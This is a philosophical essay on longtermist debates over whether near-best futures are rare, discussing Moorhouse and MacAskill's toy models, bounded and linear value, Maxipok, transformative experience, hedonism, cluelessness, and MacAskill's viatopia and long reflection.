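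Digital minds raise a similar problem. Those in the free and abundant society suffer very little, but if people own them like any other software, they might still be much worse off than they could have been. Some philosophers think it wrong to own a being with moral status even if it enjoys its work. If a digital mind dies whenever someone stops running it, there could also be an enormous number of deaths, which would be a further loss if death is bad in itself. Giving digital minds full rights might also be a mistake, because they could multiply much faster than people and soon outvote them. Someone who thinks human values are especially important might then regard almost everything worthwhile as lost.

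Rules other than first come, first served could also give the stars to the wrong owners. If everyone alive gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, many of the stars will go to people who waste them or use them to do harm. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of space as a nature reserve, which other people would see as wasting nearly all the value within reach.

Even a small difference in patience could matter. Suppose people care 2 per cent less about each successive year. They would give up half a unit of value every year from two centuries on to gain one extra unit next year, because they would value the whole loss at only about 0.44 units today. Over a million years, their descendants would lose about half a million units.

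Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe option, meaning no choice that leads to a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. The examples support this, but they don't show that any one of these flaws would remove most of a future's value. That depends on how the future's different goods combine.

### Multiplying or averaging

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the goods may multiply. In their toy model, a future has *N* features, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and gets a score between 0 and 1 for each. All scores in that range are equally likely, and no score affects another. The value of the future is

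*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*_N.

If a future's value is the product of its scores, one very low score is enough to ruin a future that does well on everything else. In an example from the paper, the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

With five features, each scoring one half on average, the mean value of a future is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only about 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat 0.48 as the best feasible value in this example, although elsewhere they put the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile.

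Their essay doesn't work out how many futures in this model would be mostly great. A future reaches half of 0.48 if the product of its five scores is at least 0.24, which happens in only about 1.5 per cent of cases. If a future's value were instead the *average* of the same five scores, the 99.9th percentile would be about 0.87, and about 69 per cent of futures would reach half of it. So even with the same features and the same chances, the share of mostly great futures depends heavily on whether we multiply or average the scores.

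The result also depends on how many features are uncertain. An easygoing liberal can say that freedom and abundance settle most of them. If only two remained uncertain, about 17 per cent of futures would reach half of the top value even when the scores are multiplied, and if only one remained, about half would. The scores may also be correlated, since a society that reflects carefully about animals will probably do the same about digital minds. If all five scores were always equal, about 13 per cent of futures would reach half of the top value.

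Some goods seem to multiply. On the total view, the value of a population is its size multiplied by its average wellbeing, so a vast population with lives barely worth living may be worth little, as may a tiny population of ecstatic people. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that someone who has health, friends and money but is severely depressed may be much closer to the median life than to the best ones. Other goods seem closer to additive. If a valley lost its music, it would be a poorer place, but its people's friendships would be worth about as much as before. Most lists of objective goods probably contain some of each kind, which would put the share of mostly-great futures between 1.5 and 69 per cent.

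### If value grows with resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't depend on the toy model. They ask how much value people could produce as they used more of the universe's matter and energy. On linear views, twice the resources can produce twice the value, and each region of space contributes value independently of the others. Classical utilitarians, who add up everyone's happiness, usually hold such a view.

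About 20 billion galaxies lie within the part of the universe that people could ever affect. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. It would also have to use its resources well. If a civilisation uses a share *r* of the resources, and gets a fraction *e* of the value that the best use would produce, then the value of its future is

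*v* = *r* × *e*.

A civilisation that used 80 per cent of the resources within reach, at 60 per cent of the best possible efficiency, would score 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6) and just miss being mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think most uses would fall far below 60 per cent. They argue that, on a linear view, one arrangement of matter probably produces the most value for the resources it uses, as hedonium would for a hedonist, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. They also think a few experiences are far better than the rest. They cite the surveys of people's most intense experiences and Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he would really have done it.

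Nearly all *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless, but we can infer little from this about which arrangements people are likely to choose. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, compares this to making cars. Almost no arrangement of metal is a working car, yet General Motors makes working cars every day.

The paper also offers a thought experiment in which you choose between two ways of spending ten years. In one, every moment is as good as the best moments of your life so far. In the other, you have three days of the best possible experience, and the rest of the time is neither good nor bad on balance. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so the three days would be worth more if the best possible experience were more than 1,200 times as good as your best moments. Most people would probably take the ten good years, though they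 may be unable to imagine what they are turning down. Some evidence also suggests that pleasure, like loudness, grows only with the logarithm of its cause, which would make extremes rarer. But this might hold within each kind of pleasure and not between kinds. For example, a second ice cream adds little to the first, but holding your newborn child might be better than any number of ice creams.

MacAskill and Assadi take no position on whether the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest. But a linear view is already fussy if most likely uses are less than half as good as the best, which is much easier to believe.

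### If value has a ceiling

Because the free and abundant society occupies only one solar system, on a linear view it is far less valuable than a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Many people find this absurd. Someone who rejects this conclusion can suppose that value has an upper bound and that a happy solar system already achieves a good part of that maximum.

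If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, and there are very many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only very slightly. A curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so in practice the view is linear again. The easygoing liberal therefore has to bound the difference that humanity makes instead. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that she might then prefer one option to another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. But they then ask whether her view would at least be easygoing.

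The answer depends on how she combines good and bad things. Let *g* be the amount of good and *b* the amount of bad in a future, and let the unit be one free and abundant society's worth. A simple bounded function, chosen here because it makes the sums easy, is *f*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + |*x*|). It gives one such society a value of 0.5 and never goes above 1 or below −1. She can apply it to the good and the bad separately and add the results,

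*f*(*g*) + *f*(−*b*),

or she can subtract the bad from the good first and apply it to what remains,

*f*(*g* − *b*).

| Future | Counted separately | Counted together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units of good, no bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 10²² units of good, 1 of bad | just under 0.50 | almost 1 |
| A million units of bad, a million and one of good | almost 0 | 0.50 |

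On the separate method, a tiny amount of bad greatly reduces the future's value. Roughly 10²² stars are within reach. If people filled all but one of them with happy societies, and the last contained equally intense misery, the future would fall just short of being mostly great. The value of the good would be almost at its upper limit, so it couldn't make up for the misery, which would already be halfway to its own limit. Even less misery would be enough if the bad counts for more than the good or has no limit. This view is therefore also fussy, since it requires a future with almost nothing bad in it.

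Counting the two together does give an easygoing view, the only one Moorhouse and MacAskill find. They object to what it implies in the last row of the table, where a million solar systems of misery and a million happy ones cancel out, making the future no better than extinction. Adding a single happy society then makes the future mostly great, which seems far too large an improvement for so small a change.

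The easygoing view that one happy solar system is already close to the best possible outcome faces a further objection if badness has no lower limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that it has none, because a hell with ten times as many people seems about ten times as bad. If the worst possible future is 10²² times further from zero than the best, even a minuscule chance of that future outweighs everything good. Someone with the easygoing view might therefore have to hope for human extinction. She could avoid this by setting a lower limit on badness, but she would then have to say that once a world is terrible enough, it hardly matters whether it gets any worse.

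These objections are strong against a view that combines total good and total bad into one number, but most easygoing liberals probably don't start from such totals. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse himself describes a different position, in which someone wants only that her own part of the universe goes as she hopes and that the rest contains nothing morally repugnant. She might expect to get both, perhaps by trading with people who want other things. He thinks such positions are harder to defend than they look, but "not totally doomed".

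### Futures below zero, and the 60–40 gamble

The lowest value in the toy model is 0, the same as extinction, but a civilisation that tormented trillions of digital minds would be much worse than none. Letting the scores run from −1 to 1 wouldn't fix this, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a society that made two terrible mistakes could score better than a society that made one.

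Moorhouse says in the discussion thread that he and MacAskill left negative futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they consider them very unlikely. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering should count for 4 to 10 times as much as comparable good things, but he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. Including negative futures wouldn't help the easygoing liberal, since it wouldn't make great futures more common. But it would make growth more dangerous, because a civilisation with bad enough values does more harm the more stars it reaches.

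The argument also leaves out people whose values don't fit a numerical scale. They can say that a flaw would be a terrible loss, but not that it would remove 90 per cent of the possible value. So Moorhouse and MacAskill have shown, at best, that most views with such a scale are fussy.

Someone can accept the scale and still be unsure which moral view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who divides her confidence equally between three views. The free and abundant society is worth 0.8 on two of them and 0.0001 on the third, the linear view. The average is about 0.53, which looks fairly easygoing, but averaging this way treats extinction and the best feasible future as equally far apart on all three views, which they think is arbitrary. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe people could affect was more than a billion times larger than anyone had thought.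 Under this method, someone who learned of the discovery would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former influence on any choice of a familiar size, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the linear view more influence, which makes the combined judgment fussier.

Many people will find the conclusion's implication about gambles the hardest to accept. If the free and abundant society is worth less than 0.6, a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would be better than getting that society for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, even as a claim about which prospect is better and not about which to choose. They suspect that something like the hedonic treadmill misleads people about utopia, because whatever is almost within reach looks close to perfect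 until people get used to it.

That would explain why people are too optimistic, but it doesn't show that they are. People who had already reached 0.9 would probably keep thinking of improvements too. And a person can reasonably trust her judgment that a wonderful society is better than a 40 per cent risk of extinction more than she trusts any rule for adding up the value of galaxies. If she does, she should conclude that something is wrong with the rules, even if she can't yet say what should replace them.

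### Surviving and flourishing

The dispute affects what people should work on. MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as roughly

*S* × *F*,

where *S* is the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe that would leave the future almost worthless, and *F* is how good the future will be if it does, as a fraction of the best feasible. For illustration, he sets *S* at 80 per cent and *F* at 10 per cent, which he says is close to what he believes. The future is then worth 8 points out of 100. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10, a gain of 2 points. Making the future perfect if humanity survives, and leaving the risk as it is, would raise it to 80, a gain of 72.

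| *S* | *F* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from a perfect future, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points |

The first three rows use MacAskill's figures. The last row shows that an easygoing liberal should put survival first if she agrees with him about the risk of catastrophe but thinks any future in which humanity survives will be close to the best.

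Nobody can fully succeed at either task, so the sizes of these gains matter less than how much a given effort would accomplish. On MacAskill's first set of figures, raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe. But people have some idea how to prevent a pandemic, and much less idea how to make a civilisation 2.5 points better for millions of years. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in importance. He also thinks fewer people work on flourishing, since nearly everyone has selfish reasons to avoid a catastrophe. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* expresses more doubt, and calls it odd that so many longtermists have changed their priorities when few have explained why.

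### Whether avoiding catastrophe is enough

*Beyond Existential Risk* criticises the rule of thumb that Bostrom called "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule makes sense only if nearly all likely futures are either almost worthless or extremely good.

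An easygoing liberal might accept that picture, because she thinks nearly every future that avoids disaster is close to the best. A very fussy person might accept it too, because if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than any other, a civilisation would either devote itself to that use or achieve almost none of the possible value.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that different groups may divide up the stars. Suppose one group controls 30 per cent of them and puts them to the best use, while the others achieve almost nothing. On a linear view, the future is worth about 0.3. If the first group had controlled 31 per cent, the future would have been a little better, even though nobody had prevented a catastrophe. The original shares might last, because a star system may be much easier to defend than to attack across interstellar distances. People might also use advanced AI to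 enforce a constitution indefinitely, since an AI system can copy itself exactly and check its goals against stored versions. Both possibilities are speculative, but if either is right, decisions in the coming century could make the future somewhat better or worse for as long as it lasts.

In their main example, terrorists with biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also permanently make society more authoritarian and less diverse, and so reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent. If the future would otherwise be worth *V*, the choice is between

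0.99 × *V* without the government and 0.95 × *V* with it.

Someone following Maxipok would choose the government, although the future is worth more on average without it. MacAskill and Assadi propose that people work on any "grand challenge", which they define as an event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, doubts that Bostrom ever thought futures divided so sharply. The commenter proposes the milder claim that *most* permanent changes that take us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been. Those changes would themselves count as existential catastrophes, so anyone following Maxipok would already try to prevent them.

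The toy model gives some reason to doubt even this milder claim, though neither side applies it here. If people permanently fix one feature of society at a random score between 0 and 1, there is only a one in ten chance that the future will be less than a tenth as good as it would be with a perfect score on that feature. On average, it will be half as good.

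## Whether the value of experience can guide long-run choices

Someone who is afraid of permanently locking in the wrong feature of society first has to decide what to aim for. On the experiential view, they should choose the future with the best experiences. This rule is simple, but following it requires knowing what the experiences would be like, comparing very different ones, and predicting which actions would bring them about. People can roughly do this when they plan a holiday, but it is much harder when the experiences belong to minds that nobody has made yet.

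### Experiences nobody has had

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) describes what she calls transformative experiences. Such an experience teaches you what something is like, which you couldn't have learnt any other way, and also changes what you care about most. Her main real example is having a first child. She introduces the idea with a story in which Dracula gives you a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who accepted are delighted, but they say you would have to become a vampire yourself to understand.

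Paul is concerned with people who choose by imagining how their lives would feel. A woman deciding whether to have a child can't know what parenthood is like for her until she is a parent, so she can't say beforehand how good it would be for her. Other parents can only tell her what it was like for them. The vampires' testimony is even less useful, because the bite may have changed their desires. If it did, their enthusiasm shows only that vampires like being vampires. The contented clerks' gratitude is weak evidence for the same reason.

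Minds unlike ours could have experiences much stranger than parenthood. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in MacAskill's series, suggests that the best experiences may be so alien that people couldn't have them and remain themselves, just as a bat couldn't learn what human life is like without ceasing to be a bat.

Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates our ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Harman's reply that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Zimmerman and Ullman compare such cases to trying a yellow grape after eating only red and green ones. Carlsmith reasons similarly when he extrapolates from the best moments people have had. This method works for experiences fairly close to our own, but we can't use it to learn what a wholly new sense would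 be like.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that people can know an experience is good without knowing what it is like. They imagine a mystery box that delights everyone who looks inside, though nobody can describe what they saw. It would be reasonable to look. This is a good reply to Paul, but it requires reports from people like oneself. Sarah Moss uses an invented statistic to show why the similarity matters. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't conclude that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is one half. For the first mind of a new kind, there would be no reports from similar minds to consult.

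Richard Pettigrew's answer to Paul is that a person can assign probabilities to how much she would value the experience, and then choose as she would under any other uncertainty. Suppose a woman rates her present life at 50, and a surgeon offers her a new sense. With probability *p* she would rate life with it at 90, and otherwise at 20. She should accept if

90*p* + 20(1 − *p*) > 50,

which is true when *p* is above about 43 per cent. If a thousand people like her have had the operation, she can estimate *p* from what they report. The first patient has to guess, and her guess settles the matter.

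Such experiences also change what people value. Pettigrew proposes that a person treat her past, present and future selves rather like citizens whose different values she must combine, giving each some weight. Paul objects that this makes a future self into a stranger, and that nobody has shown how to compare one self's ratings with another's. The first objection doesn't matter when a civilisation plans for later generations, because they really are other people, but the second becomes more serious, because those people may have very different minds. The weights also matter, because a planner who counts only the values of whoever ends up existing has no way to choose between two futures whose inhabitants would each give their own lives the top rating.

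A person might also doubt that the change would benefit *her*. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist, due to inherit a fortune, who asks his wife to regard him as having ceased to exist if he ever loses his ideals. Someone offered conversion into one of the blissful minds could likewise say that she would cease to exist, in which case the bliss would not benefit her, however good it was. A hedonist who wants the most pleasure in the world needn't care whose pleasure it is. But she would then be deciding for others, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) lists whether it is wrong to cause someone else to have a transformative experience as an open question.

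### Can pleasure settle every choice?

Even someone who knew what all these experiences were like would have to compare them. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines a traveller who can visit either Paris or Rome. If she discovers that she really wants to study certain styles of art, one city may be plainly better. But if she wants to see both the most famous church in Christendom and the most famous museum, she may find no deeper aim behind these two desires, and will just have to decide.

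People who dislike leaving decisions to bare preference have looked for a "dominant end", a single aim to which everything else is a means. Rawls says it would have to give each person a method that she could follow herself, that applied to every choice, and that guaranteed the best result if she had the facts and calculated correctly. Happiness as he understands it can't provide such a method. Rawls thinks a person is happy when she is successfully carrying out a rational plan of life and is confident of continuing, so she needs a plan before she can be happy (Reidy, 2014, *Dominant end theories*). Power and wealth are definite enough, but someone who never moderated her pursuit of them for anything else would be a fanatic. Rawls thinks the hedonist settles on pleasure by ruling out the alternatives. People can find pleasure in almost any activity, and it is a feeling, so it seems both measurable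 and humane.

Rawls doesn't think pleasure can be both a measure for comparing aims and a reasonable aim to put above all others. If pleasure is one definite quality of feeling, wanting it above everything else is as unbalanced as wanting power above everything else. If it isn't, it can't serve as a measure. Rawls thinks Sidgwick was inconsistent about this. Sidgwick defined pleasure as a feeling that people apprehend as desirable, and denied that it was a measurable quality apart from their wanting it. But he later used pleasure to weigh knowledge against beauty and friendship, and Rawls thinks only a measurable quality could do that.

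Pleasures also conflict with one another. Aristotle's good man prefers one noble year to many humdrum ones, but choosing between pleasures requires deciding how much intensity is worth how much time. Suppose one pleasure lasts two hours at 8 on a ten-point scale, and another lasts ten hours at 2. If the points measure equal amounts, the totals are 16 and 20, so the longer pleasure is better. If each additional point instead doubles the intensity, the totals are 2 × 2⁸ = 512 and 10 × 2² = 40, so the shorter one is better. Weighing pleasure against pain is similarly difficult. Petrarch said that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain, so he would consider a future with five hundred hours of pleasure for each equally intense hour of pain worse than nothing, while Bentham would consider it magnificent.

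According to Rawls, economists' utility functions don't help a person order her preferences, because they represent her choices only once those preferences are in order.

A hedonist can reply that Rawls attacked a method, while she is defending a theory of value. *Welfare Happiness Ethics* (Sumner 1996) describes a form of hedonism that is only about the nature of welfare, and it could be true even if nobody could use it to make calculations. In the same way, a road can be the quickest route to a town even if no driver has a clock. A hedonist can also avoid the charge of fanaticism by following Sidgwick's advice to care directly about things other than pleasure.

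This answer saves hedonism as a theory, but it gives planners no way to weigh how long a pleasure lasts against how intense it is. They may be sure that the more pleasant future is better and still not know whether a century of calm is more pleasant than a decade of ecstasy.

For Rawls, it does little harm if reason doesn't pick out one correct plan of life, because once principles of justice protect everyone's claims, each person may settle her own priorities as she likes. But a civilisation that designs minds can't leave the choice to the minds it hasn't designed yet. Its engineers will have to decide how much ecstasy to give up for calm, or leave it to chance.

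### What our actions will lead to

In 2000, James Lenman argued against consequentialism on the grounds that people have almost no idea what the consequences of their actions will be. A driver who brakes for a cat may change who meets whom that evening, and so who is alive in five hundred years.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues that much of this ignorance is harmless. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her on the kerb, and you have no more reason to expect one than the other. The two possibilities cancel out, so you can decide by the effects you foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

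She is more worried about cases in which people have systematic reasons on both sides, which she calls complex cluelessness. In notes to an interview with her, 80,000 Hours gives the example of increasing economic growth. Growth might fund better protection against pandemics and make people more generous, but it might also bring dangerous weapons sooner. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

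Suppose a growth programme does 10 units of good in the next few decades. With probability *p* it also improves the far future by 1,000 units, and otherwise it makes the far future worse by the same amount. Its expected value is

10 + 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.4, the result is −190, and if *p* is 0.6, it is 210. Someone who thinks the evidence supports any figure between those two can't say whether the programme is good or bad. The maximality rule, one principle for such cases, permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every reasonable estimate. Here it permits both funding the programme and refusing. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that this rule is plausible and that, because indirect effects matter so much, it is hard to reconcile with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they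 can with their money and time.

An orthodox Bayesian would tell the funder to act on her best single estimate. This always gives an answer, but the programme is worth 30 at an estimate of 0.51 and −10 at 0.49. It is hard to believe that anyone's evidence about the next thousand years could distinguish between those estimates.

According to Friederich in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Greaves's own response is to choose projects that aim at the long term from the start, instead of hoping that short-term projects happen to have good distant effects. This seems sensible when a project prevents something that couldn't be undone. If an asteroid would have killed everyone, deflecting it certainly makes a lasting difference. But whether that difference is good depends on what the survivors do, and a hedonist who expected them to create more misery than pleasure would have to regret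 the rescue.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a more serious problem than she believes. Perhaps real stories are never exact mirror images, since people nearly always know some small fact that favours one over the other. If so, they can't ignore the possible dictator even in a simple case like the one at the kerb.

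Anyone who cares about consequences has this problem, including perfectionists and Yudkowsky. It is worst for people who think that only experience matters and that all of it counts equally, however distant, because they have no other basis for choosing. A town with a debt to the fishing families' grandchildren has a reason to pay it that doesn't depend on who will be alive in five hundred years.

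### A choice between two futures

Suppose the council of a rich civilisation has solved these problems and knows exactly what it would be like to live in each of two futures. One is a bliss future. The other is a mixed future, whose people have difficult projects, close friends and a good deal of ordinary pleasure. The council's members still don't know which account of a good future is correct. They give a credence of 0.5 to the experiential view, 0.3 to fun theory and 0.2 to the view that achievement and meaning matter most. Each future gets a score from 0 to 1 under each view.

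| | Credence | Bliss future | Mixed future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential view | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fun theory | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Achievement and meaning | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Expected value | | 0.525 | 0.47 |

The bliss future wins, although half the council's confidence lies with views on which it is nearly worthless. If the members move 0.05 of their credence from the experiential view to the other two in proportion, the credences become 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22. The bliss future then falls to about 0.48 and the mixed future rises to about 0.51, which reverses their order. The two are equal when the experiential view has a credence of about 0.467. Hardly anyone could honestly say whether their confidence in a philosophical theory was 45 or 50 per cent.

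The table also puts all three views on one scale and treats a score of 1 as worth the same on each. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this arbitrary. If a point on the experiential view were worth only 0.85 of a point on the others, then with the same credences the bliss future would score 0.45 and the mixed future about 0.46.

The council could instead keep both options open while people think further. Suppose this leads with probability *q* to the best future, worth 1 on whichever view is correct, and otherwise to a future worth nothing. Waiting is then worth *q*, so it beats both options if *q* is above 52.5 per cent. If people could only ever choose between these two futures, even infallible reflection would be worth 0.92, because neither future is worth more than 0.6 on the achievement view. Waiting would then have to succeed about 57 per cent of the time. If success again led to a future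 worth 1, but failure led to one worth 0.2, a success rate of about 41 per cent would be enough.

### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed waiting of this kind for humanity as a whole. In what they call the long reflection, humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what the best society would be before trying to build it. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) treats this as one possible form of viatopia, his term for a society on track for a near-best future. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but gets a good education, or to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to see where they are.

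MacAskill prefers this to utopianism because every generation has designed perfect societies that its descendants found appalling. He also prefers it to fixing the most urgent problems one by one, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. He thinks that approach would give too little guidance if AI far more capable than people created many enormous problems at once. People would have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down so they could become wiser first.

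Some of the features MacAskill suggests would be useful whatever people were aiming for, much like Rawls's primary goods. These are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low risks of catastrophe. Other features would help a society choose its direction. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, and help people to reflect on their values and want to do so. Its debates should let better arguments win over time, and its decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value. It should be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

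An annotated version of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia precisely as a society whose expected value is at least 50 per cent of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. An outcome here is a society's whole history, so someone who thinks a coup spoils everything that follows can count the coup against that outcome.

The threshold fits poorly with the idea of keeping options open. If the expectation includes uncertainty about which moral view is right, the council in the example could commit itself irrevocably to bliss, get 0.525, and qualify as a viatopia, even though it would have no more steering to do. MacAskill might reply that the definition uses the credences of a well-informed observer, who would be less confident about bliss than the council is. But the list of features expresses his idea better than the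 threshold does.

### Would people agree, or trade?

Reflection is of little use if it leaves people disagreeing more than they did before. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that this could easily happen, just as walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Much present agreement may also come from pressure to conform. In 1890, for example, under intense pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church received a revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of.

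According to the essay, if there are objective moral truths, people may find the correct view so strange that they don't want to act on it, or avoid learning it. If there aren't, nothing seems to make different people converge on exactly the same view. Even two convinced hedonists might disagree about which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently, and each might then see the other's ideal future as a waste of nearly everything. The experiential view therefore narrows the choice much less than it first appears to.

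Wealth might make people more generous, since someone who already has every comfort loses little by helping others. The essay gives reason to doubt this too. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent real return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that return.

Forethought is more hopeful about trade. A collector with a tiny share of the world's wealth can still acquire most of the coins that show Julius Caesar, because few other people want them as much. Similarly, people who would be content with a free and abundant society could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians took every other reachable galaxy, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

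Trade does less for people who all want as many resources as possible. Suppose a hedonist and a fun theorist each control half of the stars, with the scores in the table. If each builds her own favourite future, the hedonist gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 by her own standard, and the fun theorist gets 0.525 by hers. Both would prefer to build a hybrid future, in which people were extremely happy and always learning, if it scored 0.7 on each view. But if the hedonist thinks one particular arrangement of matter produces far more pleasure than any other, a hybrid probably won't come close to 0.7 for her.

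Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torment them unless people who do care hand over their share of the stars. If misery counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could outweigh everything gained from trade. Trade also doesn't help a view that nobody with power holds, so it works badly if a small group controls everything. Given all this, MacAskill now estimates that a future in which humanity survives has an expected value of 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible future, up from his earlier estimate of below 1 per cent.

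### What waiting costs

Roughly sixty million people die every year, and some of them might have lived much longer if a civilisation had used all its abilities immediately. On a person-affecting view, these deaths are a strong reason not to delay for a debate. On the total view, a century's delay is only about one ten-millionth of a future that lasts a billion years, and the greater danger is that something destroys the civilisation while it deliberates. With a 0.1 per cent risk of destruction each year, it has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, so the council's reflection would have to succeed 58 per cent of the time instead of 52.5. Its chance of surviving a thousand years would be about 37 per cent, and then even infallible reflection would have a lower expected value than immediate bliss.

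This is why very low risk has to come first on MacAskill's list. He adds that the reflection needn't take long if AI can do a vast amount of thinking quickly. People would still have to understand and accept the results, which might take generations.

No procedure is neutral between the views it is supposed to judge. A society arranged so that better arguments win will suit people who think the truth comes from argument, but not someone who thinks it comes from revelation. The monk in the valley may see open options as a temptation and a lifelong vow as the point of his life. MacAskill's list also includes variety and arrangements that nobody can easily overturn, so at least the procedure itself would be hard to change. A reader of his newsletter wondered whether a society should remain a viatopia forever and never settle on a final answer. That would protect people from a great mistake,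 but if they never commit to anything on a large scale, they may also miss most of what a hedonist or a perfectionist hopes for.

The voting rule and the timing of the bargaining can also determine the outcome. Under majority rule, most people could ban something that does them no harm and that a minority values above all else. If people bargain while they are still fairly poor, many of them will settle for health, comfort and safety, and others will be able to get the rest of the universe by giving up little in return. If they wait until they are enormously rich, they may all want more galaxies.

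Somebody also has to govern while the debate continues. If one expedition leaves for the stars before it ends, that expedition settles part of the question alone. A body that could stop every such expedition could also impose its own answer, and it would need a right to rule that few voters have shown any sign of granting. Another reader of the newsletter objected to the word "we", arguing that if "we" could hold a productive discussion about where to go, we would have done so already. That is too pessimistic about smaller questions, since countries have agreed to ban some weapons and to leave Antarctica largely alone, but those agreements did not have to hold while people worked out the meaning of life.

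### Choices that can't wait

Arguments from the value of experience are much stronger when the experience is severe suffering. People know what intense pain is like, and they don't need an exact scale to see that it is bad, because nearly every view in the dispute agrees that it is. When a doctor relieves it, the patient benefits the same day. Rachel McKinnon makes a related point in reply to Paul, arguing that someone whose present life is unbearable can reasonably choose a change without knowing what the new life will be like, because she knows enough about the one she has.

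The same reasoning applies to animals and digital minds. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought, and chickens can't organise or protest. If they feel pain and fear, as they seem to, their experience is a strong reason to change how farmers keep them, and accepting that reason doesn't require a theory of the best future. Designers of digital minds have a similar reason not to build anything that might be in agony. The distant effects are uncertain in these cases, as in all others, but refusing to relieve agony wouldn't make them easier to predict.

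Uncertainty about experience is also a reason to avoid commitments that nobody could undo, such as converting every mind to one design or filling every reachable star system with one thing. This doesn't always favour doing nothing, because inaction can be irreversible too. A person who dies while others deliberate can't take part in what they decide, and if humanity dies out, nobody can reconsider.

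In a reversible experiment, by contrast, a volunteer could spend a year with a raised level of happiness or a new sense, then return to her old condition and describe it, somewhat as people in Karnofsky's waiting room can come back and try another door. Her report might be biased if the year had changed her permanently, but it would still be better evidence than anyone has now. The minds of the bliss future could not take part in such a trial, because they have never been anything else and could not tell anyone how it felt.
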